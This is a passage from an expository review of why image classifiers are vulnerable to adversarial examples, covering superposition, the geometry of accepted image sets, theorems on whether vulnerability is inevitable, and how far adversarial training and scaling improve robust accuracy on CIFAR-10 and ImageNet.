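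More evidence comes from toy models, where researchers choose the features and can measure their overlap exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often the features were present, from 100% to 10% of the time, because networks use more superposition when features are rarer and seldom interfere. They then searched for small changes to the input that would spoil the reconstruction. The networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99 under an attack developed by Elhage and colleagues, who had first linked superposition to adversarial examples. Vulnerability also rose with superposition under a gradient attack, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

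Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The other toy experiment avoids this by keeping the data the same and training the networks on adversarial inputs. These networks became more robust and used less superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspected that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount.

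Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed how the arrangement of classes in a network's representation could affect which attacks work. Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with class 1 in the direction (1, 0) and class 2 in the direction (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the representation along the difference, (−1, 1). If class 3 lies at (1, 1)/√2, its overlap (dot product) with this movement is zero, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the evidence for it. If class 3 lies at (1, −1)/√2 instead, the overlap is −√2, so lowering the evidence for class 3 helps turn class 1 into class 2.

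In their own toy task, each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the network has to pick the class with the most. The network first compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Since the rule is known, Stevinson and colleagues could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing the right answer. For an ℓ2 budget, they proved that the best way to raise the score of class t relative to class s is a perturbation proportional to

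Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₜ and wₛ are the readout weights of the two classes. PGD, which had no access to this formula, found nearly the same directions. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. These results also qualify the linear account. The toy network is entirely linear, but when its classes don't overlap, a perturbation can change its answer only by changing the evidence enough to change the right answer too. Linearity lets small effects add up, but in this network irrelevant inputs affect the answer because the classes overlap.

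The account also predicts when perturbations will transfer between networks. A perturbation that exploits one arrangement of features should work on another network with the same arrangement, even a rotated copy, because rotation preserves every overlap between features. In a network with a different arrangement, the perturbation's small effects may cancel instead. Training tends to assign directions that interfere less to features that often occur together, so Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated.

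| Correlations in the toy data | Similarity of arrangements across training runs (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Across all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarities are correlations between the overlaps in separately trained networks. When the data had strong correlations, networks could arrange their features in few ways, and nearly every attack transferred. Ilyas and colleagues also trace transfer to the data, but they attribute it to networks learning the same fragile patterns. If overlaps explain transfer, networks could learn identical features and still not share adversarial examples, because they might arrange those features differently.

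### Superposition in trained image networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real image network, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. They usually train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time.

Gorton and Lewis's fourth line of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders fitted to four versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, one standard and three robust, with ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoders could use the same number of directions, they rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and said that they could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training concentrates a layer's activity in fewer directions, which would make the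 activity easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active dictionary directions in the standard network. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 on average and images perturbed with PGD activated 351, as one would expect if the attack works by activating many overlapping features. But a single-step attack raised the number only to 128. They noted that they could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network. The ResNet-18 results therefore suggest that robust training reduces superposition, but leave open whether reducing superposition would make a network robust.

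Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, questioned even the effect of robust training. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from each dictionary direction's share p of the total activity:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the activity count as four features. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2 features. Dividing this count, F, by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

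Adversarial training sometimes increased this number, whereas it should always reduce it if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. The number usually fell in small networks and on harder tasks, by as much as 60% with ten classes. It rose in large networks trained on easy tasks, up to double the original. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. These results don't directly contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks favour a reduction. Both studies also depend on how well sparse autoencoders recover real features. But networks can evidently become more robust while using more features per unit, so robustness doesn't require less superposition in this sense. It may require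 a safer arrangement of the features, which F doesn't measure.

Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by looking only at the final readout, where the features are the classes and the overlaps can be calculated from the weights. They trained vision transformers, the main type of self-attention network for images, and reduced the representation to a few dimensions just before the readout. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards every class and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps. They left out the original class and the new one because those two would match the prediction automatically.

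The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

| Dimensions before the readout | Correlation with predicted pattern | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
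| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

With two dimensions, the overlaps predict the side effects of an attack very well. When a truck becomes a car, for example, the perturbation also pushes the image towards "ship" and away from "horse". With ten dimensions for ten classes, the prediction is poor, but the network is just as vulnerable. Because robust accuracy stays steady, Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability isn't simply a loss of capacity. The steady accuracy also means that overlap in the readout can't be the main cause of vulnerability in the wider networks. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but they didn't measure it in this experiment. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and suggest that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

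Overlap can also appear in networks that aren't deliberately compressed. Stevinson and colleagues found that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that a 384-dimensional representation effectively used. With the mildest penalty they tried, which they also used in their other experiments, the representation effectively used 29 dimensions, and the correlation with the predicted pattern was 0.14. With the strongest, it used 6, and the correlation was 0.79. So overlap in the readout matters most in heavily compressed networks.

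The evidence about transfer is weaker for image networks than for toy models. Separately trained vision transformers arranged the CIFAR-10 classes similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, as the explanation requires. But the transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% all come from the toy task. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs, the order of the classes varied randomly from run to run. If the explanation is right, there should be little transfer through the readout between such networks.

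Superposition could make a brain vulnerable in the same way if its visual areas represent more features than they have dimensions. The cortex has far more neurons than a network layer has units, which leaves more room for features. But the number of neurons sets only an upper limit on the number of dimensions. A population whose neurons' activity rises and falls together uses far fewer dimensions than it has neurons, much like the transformer with weight decay. A brain might also arrange its features so that the overlaps do little harm. This remains a conjecture for the brain because all of these experiments used artificial networks.

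### The images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues studied the network's inputs and outputs rather than its layers. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above some high threshold, usually 0.9. For "cat", this includes photographs of cats and anything else that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

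To sample the set, they started from an image with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the log-probability of "cat", moved the image a step in that direction, clipped its values to the permitted range, and repeated these steps until the probability passed the threshold. They ran the whole procedure up to a million times, which gave a large collection of images that the network accepts.

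They then measured in how many directions the collection varies. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the collection along its principal directions. The participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If a collection varies equally in three directions, the ratio is 3² / 3 = 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.2² / 1.02, or about 1.4, because a direction with little variance adds little to the ratio. Salvatore and colleagues compared the ratio for each network with the ratio for real photographs of the same class. For CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, they sampled images that matched a caption such as "a photo of a cat".

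| Network | Values in each image | Images the network accepts | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, large images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

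Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction had ten possible settings, 10 directions would give 10¹⁰ images and 3,060 directions would give 10³⁰⁶⁰.

The CLIP figures show that CLIP can be driven to extreme scores from noise in nearly any direction, but they don't show how it treats images it would ordinarily accept. The threshold was a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, while real photographs score only about 0.3 with a simple caption and noise scores about 0.25. The sampled set therefore excludes typical photographs of what the caption describes. The set's ratio was also about the same for a caption of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

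### From a large set to a nearby one

The more directions a set extends in, the fewer there are in which a point can be far from it. In a D-dimensional space, a random point is certain to lie away from a flat d-dimensional set only in the other D − d directions. Salvatore and colleagues worked out the average squared distance from a random image to filled ellipsoids placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. It was about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions and about 50 for those with all 3,072.

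That model alone doesn't produce distances as small as those of adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while changing each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 gives a distance of at most 1.7. Distances fell further in actual networks, where the squared distance from noise to the accepted set was about 600 for the sets with the lowest participation ratios and approached zero for those with the highest. When Salvatore and colleagues started the search from photographs of other classes, with "truck" as the target, a network's distance from photographs closely followed its distance from noise.

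Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, though none had been trained to lower the ratio. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't become fully robust until its accepted sets are about as low-dimensional as those of people. They consider this explanation more useful than blaming the number of pixels, because training can change the sets.

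The correlation supports this more weakly than it may seem. A million images of pure noise at this size would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, the same as the standard network's accepted set. If a slight change is enough for a network to classify noise as a "cat", the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays high, but if the network requires large changes, the samples take on some structure and the ratio falls. The ratio and the distance from noise therefore measure nearly the same thing, and we would expect both to correlate with robustness, whatever its cause. A network can also become much more robust while its ratio stays high. One with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples still looked like noise.

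The paper compares samples from four networks side by side. For the network with the highest robust accuracy of the four, 71.07%, some images that began as noise became recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These classes had the lowest ratios, from 80 to 140. But even in robust networks, the main directions in which the accepted images vary matched those of real photographs hardly better than chance.

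### Do photographs stand in for human vision?

Salvatore and colleagues used photographs as a stand-in for a human perceptual manifold, which they did not measure. But people also recognise cats in images that no camera would produce. For example, someone who sees a cat in a photograph will still see it after faint noise changes the pixel values in any direction.

Taken strictly, this objection is correct. People still see a cat after a photograph of one is changed slightly in any direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of images, so the set of images they see as cats has 3,072 dimensions as well. The same is true of the set of images accepted by any network whose probabilities change smoothly, including the most robust one, because an image slightly above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change.

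Faint noise hardly changes the participation ratio, however, because the ratio gives little weight to directions with little variance. Suppose photographs of cats have a ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding random changes of 8/255 to every value would raise the ratio only to about 10.3. Faint noise therefore can't raise a ratio of 10 to 250, let alone to 3,060.

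Other images could narrow the gap much more. A person may also recognise a cat that fills a quarter of a picture when the rest is television static. On the same assumptions, a collection of such pictures would have a ratio of about 230, close to that of the most robust networks. The comparison is uneven because the network's images come from a search that begins in noise, while the human ones come from a camera. The network's accepted set also includes the cat photographs it confidently labels correctly. If Salvatore and colleagues had sampled only those, the network's ratio would have been close to that of photographs. The figure of 10 is therefore best read as a lower limit for people, and the size of the gap is uncertain.

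A standard network gives over 90% probability to "cat" for images that look like pure noise. In this it differs from people, who don't see a clear cat in nearly every patch of noise. But these fooling images don't by themselves show that the network confuses dogs with cats.

The geometry would also apply to a brain. If the images that a brain accepts as cats were spread through the whole space, every photograph of a dog would lie close to one of them. Nobody can run the same search on a person, because each step needs a gradient. People don't see cats in ordinary noise, which suggests that the images they accept as cats are spread less densely through noise than those a standard network accepts. A few images that people would accept as cats could still lie close to a photograph of a dog, in directions that random noise would almost never take.

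## Must every image classifier be vulnerable?

Some researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples follow from the high dimension of images alone. If they are right, a network's design and training hardly matter, and a brain that performs the same task must have adversarial examples too. But each proof assumes something about how images are distributed in the space of possible pixel values, so its relevance to vision depends on whether photographs fit that assumption.

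### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced photographs with points in 500-dimensional space so that they could analyse the task exactly. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. Measuring a point's distance from the centre and comparing it with 1.15 always gives the right answer, with a margin of 0.15 on each side.

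Suppose instead that a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere. The errors stay as far as possible from the other points, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. This is an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the rule that a circle encloses the most area for its perimeter. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a latitude of 78.5°, far from most places. In 500 dimensions, however, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. The height of a random point above the equator is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. The top 1% of points start 2.33 standard deviations up, so the cap starts at a height of

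2.33 / √500 ≈ 0.10,

which is a latitude of only 6°. A typical point is therefore about 0.10 from an error, although the two spheres are 0.3 apart. In n dimensions, with an error rate of μ, the average distance is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
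| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.094 | 0.013 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points only along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. In three networks of very different sizes, the errors were about as far away as each network's error rate allowed, so the design of the network made little difference on this task.

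The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors, so it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. One of the three networks, whose units square their inputs, classified perfectly after training on 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. After training on only a million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points but did have adversarial examples.

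Real images leave much more room for robustness. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images, yet the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was only 1.3, much closer than the geometry required. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a general method for estimating this limit from data in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) and applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most settings, the best robust networks of the time were far less robust than the limit allowed.

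A version of the sphere argument does hold for photographs if random noise is added to them. Suppose every value of a photograph gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the distribution of photographs. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1, the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 5.5, but a noisy copy is typically within 0.23 of an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that even networks trained on noisy images misclassified some noisy copies of most CIFAR-10 test images.

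### Cubes and generators

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem for the cube that covers even perfect classifiers. It assumes that the classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the cube, and that images of that class are nowhere more than U times as dense as uniform noise. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that it has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

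1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the images of a class were uniform noise, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the formula would give 99.3%. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than five brightness levels. But U grows very quickly when images have any structure. If each of the 3,072 values stays within 90% of its range, U is 1/0.9 multiplied by itself 3,072 times, or about 10¹⁴⁰. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10, or 46 levels in every value. Photographs have far more structure than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

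The theorem is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm. At a budget of 8/255, the basic formula gives a negative number even when U is 1. A tighter version helps only when the classifier assigns the class a small share of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether dimension matters by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier. It also doubles the ℓ2 size of the image, so the extra dimensions make no real difference. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training, so the complexity of the images seems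 to matter more than their dimension. Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption, that a smooth function generates each image from d random numbers with a normal distribution. Let L be the most that the image can change when those numbers move by one unit. If no class has more than half of the images, the share of images that a change of size η can push into another class is at least

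1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)² / 2).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on d. If L is 1, 2L is about 20% of the typical size of an image when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000.

To apply the bound, Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that changing an image by 10% of its ℓ2 norm would be enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of only about 0.02% fooled the standard networks they tested, and 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. The bound therefore leaves most of the networks' vulnerability unexplained.

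### Learning from too few examples

A robust classifier might exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian clouds of points with opposite centres. The noise in each value can be much larger than the difference between the classes, but a classifier that adds up many values averages most of it out. In the case studied, a single example is enough to learn a rule with an error rate of 1%. But that rule is still slightly wrong in many values, and an attacker can exploit all the small mistakes at once. To resist an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size, any learning method needs more examples by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring constants and a logarithmic term, where d is the number of values in each point. For points with 10,000 values, √d is 100.

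The result depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every value is either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. With a similar rounding step, networks needed far fewer examples to become robust on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but the step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

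An adversarially trained network could classify its CIFAR-10 training images correctly even under attack, but on new images its accuracy fell from about 87% without an attack to 47% with one. The network could evidently represent a rule that was robust on the training set but not on new images. This supports the explanation based on scarce data, though it doesn't show how many more images would be enough.

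The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's errors under attack into a part that depends on correct labels and a part that depends only on whether the attack changes its answers. A learner can reduce the second part using unlabelled images. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models more data can widen the difference between robust and standard classifiers' error rates on unperturbed data.

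### Networks that are too small

The size of the network may also limit robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. They proved that a function with p adjustable parameters that fits n examples in d dimensions closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

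√(nd / p).

The proof works by counting functions. In high dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output at almost every point, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The chance that a given function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can produce roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². A smooth fit, with L around 1, therefore needs about n·d parameters, although n are usually enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth.

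The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits the examples more closely than the noise justifies, so stopping training earlier could avoid the limit. The theorem also assumes that the parameters aren't enormous and that the inputs are spread out roughly like points on a high-dimensional sphere. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses two-layer networks with unrestricted parameters, a case Bubeck and Sellke had left open. The original theorem concerns functions with numerical outputs, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends its argument for extra parameters to classifiers.

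Bubeck and Sellke speculated that a robust ImageNet network would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Their estimate depends heavily on d, the effective dimension of the images, which they guessed was a couple of thousand. Another estimate they cited was about 40. With 14 million images, that would make n·d only 560 million, which is within the range of existing networks. The theorem gives a minimum size for a smooth fit and doesn't imply that a large network will learn one.

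### Classes that fill little of the space

The inevitability theorems do not rule out a robust classifier when each class occupies a tiny part of image space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robustness requires this kind of concentration in at least one class. If a classifier resists ℓ2 changes of size ε on nearly all inputs, nearly all the images of some class must lie in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε), where n is now the number of dimensions and the space has a radius of 1.

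Small regions aren't enough, because two classes might share one. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if images of each class rarely fall within 2ε of another class's region. The classifier gives the same label to everything within ε of a class's region. They illustrated this on a sphere, with one class entirely within 0.1 of a pole and the other spread evenly over the rest. The first class is so dense at the pole that Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing. Its points are equally likely to be at any distance from the pole up to 0.1, so if the classifier's boundary is 0.1 from the pole, a change of 0.01 can move only a tenth of them across it. Nearly all of the other class lies near the equator, far from the boundary.

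Photographs seem to be concentrated in this way. Salvatore and colleagues found that the photographs in an ImageNet class vary mainly along about 20 directions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank each high-resolution image to several sizes. As resolution rose, the share of image space that each class occupied fell exponentially, which undermines the assumptions of most inevitability theorems. But the networks they tested, including some designed to be robust, were easier to fool at higher resolutions.

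This combination is hard to explain by the geometry of the space alone. The researchers left open whether the cause is how images are distributed in the space or how the networks are designed. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives some reason to consider design, because its result concerns convolutional networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from images.

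Concentrated classes can also make robust learning difficult. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that when data vary in only a few directions, an attacker can move an image away from the data in many others. Ordinary training images constrain the network's answers along the few directions but barely constrain them along the rest. Pal and colleagues proved only that a robust classifier exists, and finding one may take an impractical amount of computation.

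### Does human vision refute inevitability?

People keep their answers under perturbations that fool standard networks, which might suggest that vulnerability isn't inevitable. Pal and colleagues treat human vision as an example of a robust classifier and infer that natural images must be concentrated. Fawzi and colleagues are more cautious, writing that either small perturbations exist that fool people, or no smooth generator with many random inputs can produce the full range of natural images. Schmidt and colleagues object that a bound covering both people and networks doesn't explain why the same perturbations fool networks but not people.

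The first possibility remains open because nobody has run a white-box attack on a person. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, two classifiers that agree on nearly all images must share some adversarial perturbations. This result would apply to a person and an accurate network. An attack on the network alone wouldn't necessarily find the shared perturbations, so people's resistance to ordinary attacks doesn't contradict the theorem.

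The theorems may not conflict with human robustness, because they might guarantee only perturbations larger than those people are known to resist. For example, Fawzi and colleagues' bound for CIFAR-10 would be consistent with a person resisting a change of 0.02% of an image's size but not one of 10%.

A better argument against inevitability relies on the distances between photographs rather than on how people respond to attacks. Consider a classifier that compares an image with every possible photograph and returns the label of the nearest one. If no photograph of a dog is within 2ε of a photograph of anything else, no perturbation of size ε can make this classifier mislabel a dog. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it would fail only if a photograph of a dog and a photograph of something else, such as a truck, could differ by 16 brightness levels or less in every pixel value. That might happen with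 a few tiny or blurred pictures, but it is hard to believe that it would happen with most large, clear ones. A robust classifier therefore very probably exists at the usual budgets, although this one would be impossible to build.

Human vision may still have adversarial examples. The argument about noisy copies also applies to people if the image alone determines a person's answer. Suppose someone misnames 1% of the copies of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph when the noise has a standard deviation of half the brightness range. At least half of the copies must then lie within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.2 of an image the person misnames, which is less than one brightness level per value if spread evenly. In practice, a person's answers to such pictures would vary from one viewing to the next, which weakens the conclusion. The errors would also lie near pictures full of static, and the argument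 doesn't show whether any lie near clear photographs.

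## How much of the vulnerability can training remove?

The distances between photographs suggest that robust classifiers exist at the usual perturbation budgets, so the practical question is how close training can get to one. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, but most of the lasting progress has come from adversarial training.

### Training against an attacker

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on examples made with a single gradient step. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that researchers still use:

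min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, and E for the average over training images. The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most on each image. The outer minimization finds the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

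Nobody can solve either part exactly for a deep network, so the training program alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Run several steps of PGD on each image to raise the loss within the budget.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Move on to the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the network has changed.

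Madry and colleagues justified adjusting the weights in this way with a theorem about maxima. If δ is the worst perturbation, the worst-case loss has the same slope with respect to the weights as the ordinary loss at x + δ, with δ held fixed. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, but attacks from many random starting points ended at similar losses, which suggested that the approximation was good.

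Adversarial training would lower the texture weight in the earlier example, where the classifier gives outline a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 40. If the texture weight fell to zero, an attacker who could lower each measurement by 0.2 would reduce a typical dog's score only from 1 to 0.8, and the classifier would still recognise the dog.

Training a network to resist adversarial examples takes extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), used ten attack steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10. They estimated that with such an attack, each round of training takes nine times as much computation.

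### The best scores so far

The RobustBench tables that Croce and colleagues publish show how much the method has improved on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 49.25%. The best network from 2020 scores 65.87%, and the best from 2023 scores 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, and their network still ranked first in May 2026.

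Progress has been slow since then. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reached 74.97% with a vision transformer trained for 10,000 passes instead of the more usual 2,000. This network is not in the RobustBench tables, but its score appears to be the highest so far for adversarial training alone.

The MeanSparse method seemed to do slightly better. It suppresses small variations of features around their averages in a network that has already been through adversarial training. Bunzel lists a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. The RobustBench tables list the same network at only 73.10%, with no explanation for the difference. The lower number is safer to use, since a better attack can only lower robust accuracy. All six MeanSparse networks in the tables score slightly below an unmodified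 network with the same design and almost the same clean accuracy, so the method may not improve robustness at all.

On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the highest score in the tables is 59.68%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% with their best network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, mainly by using a larger network and more data. They increased the network from about 200 million parameters to a billion, and the training set from about a million labelled images to more than a billion captioned ones. To reduce the computation needed, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks, then finished with larger images and stronger attacks. Their best network has far fewer parameters than the 10 to 100 billion that Bubeck and Sellke thought a robust ImageNet network might need, but it is still far from fully robust.

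| Network | Images and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 79% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 78% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.52% | 0% | 0% |
| Best in the RobustBench tables | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76% |
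| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 85% |

The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. At these budgets, adversarial training preserves at least three-quarters of the answers that an attack would overturn in a standard network. This is hard to reconcile with the view that, for almost every image, there is a very similar one that a deep network must get wrong. But these scores are upper limits and apply only to small changes measured by one norm.

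### What more scale would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the missing quarter on CIFAR-10 was just a matter of scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on generated sets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted a formula to the results:

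L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E.

L is the loss, which here combines performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E.

The fit suggested that earlier networks had been too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same computation as the earlier leader, which had 267 million. The smaller network was trained on more images and scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger one. According to the formula, when the generated images are good and ten times more computation is available, the network and the training set should each be about three times larger.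 The team applied this rule with more computation to train the 73.71% network, using 500 million training samples and seven generated images for every real one.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is roughly a billion times the computation used to train their best network.

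An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and this one is based on a single family of convolutional networks and a single training method. Other networks or training methods might level off at a different point. The transformer of Wu and colleagues scored only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence of where another limit would be. Still, the forecast makes it unlikely that enlarging the current method alone will solve the problem.

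### When the attacked image is no longer a horse

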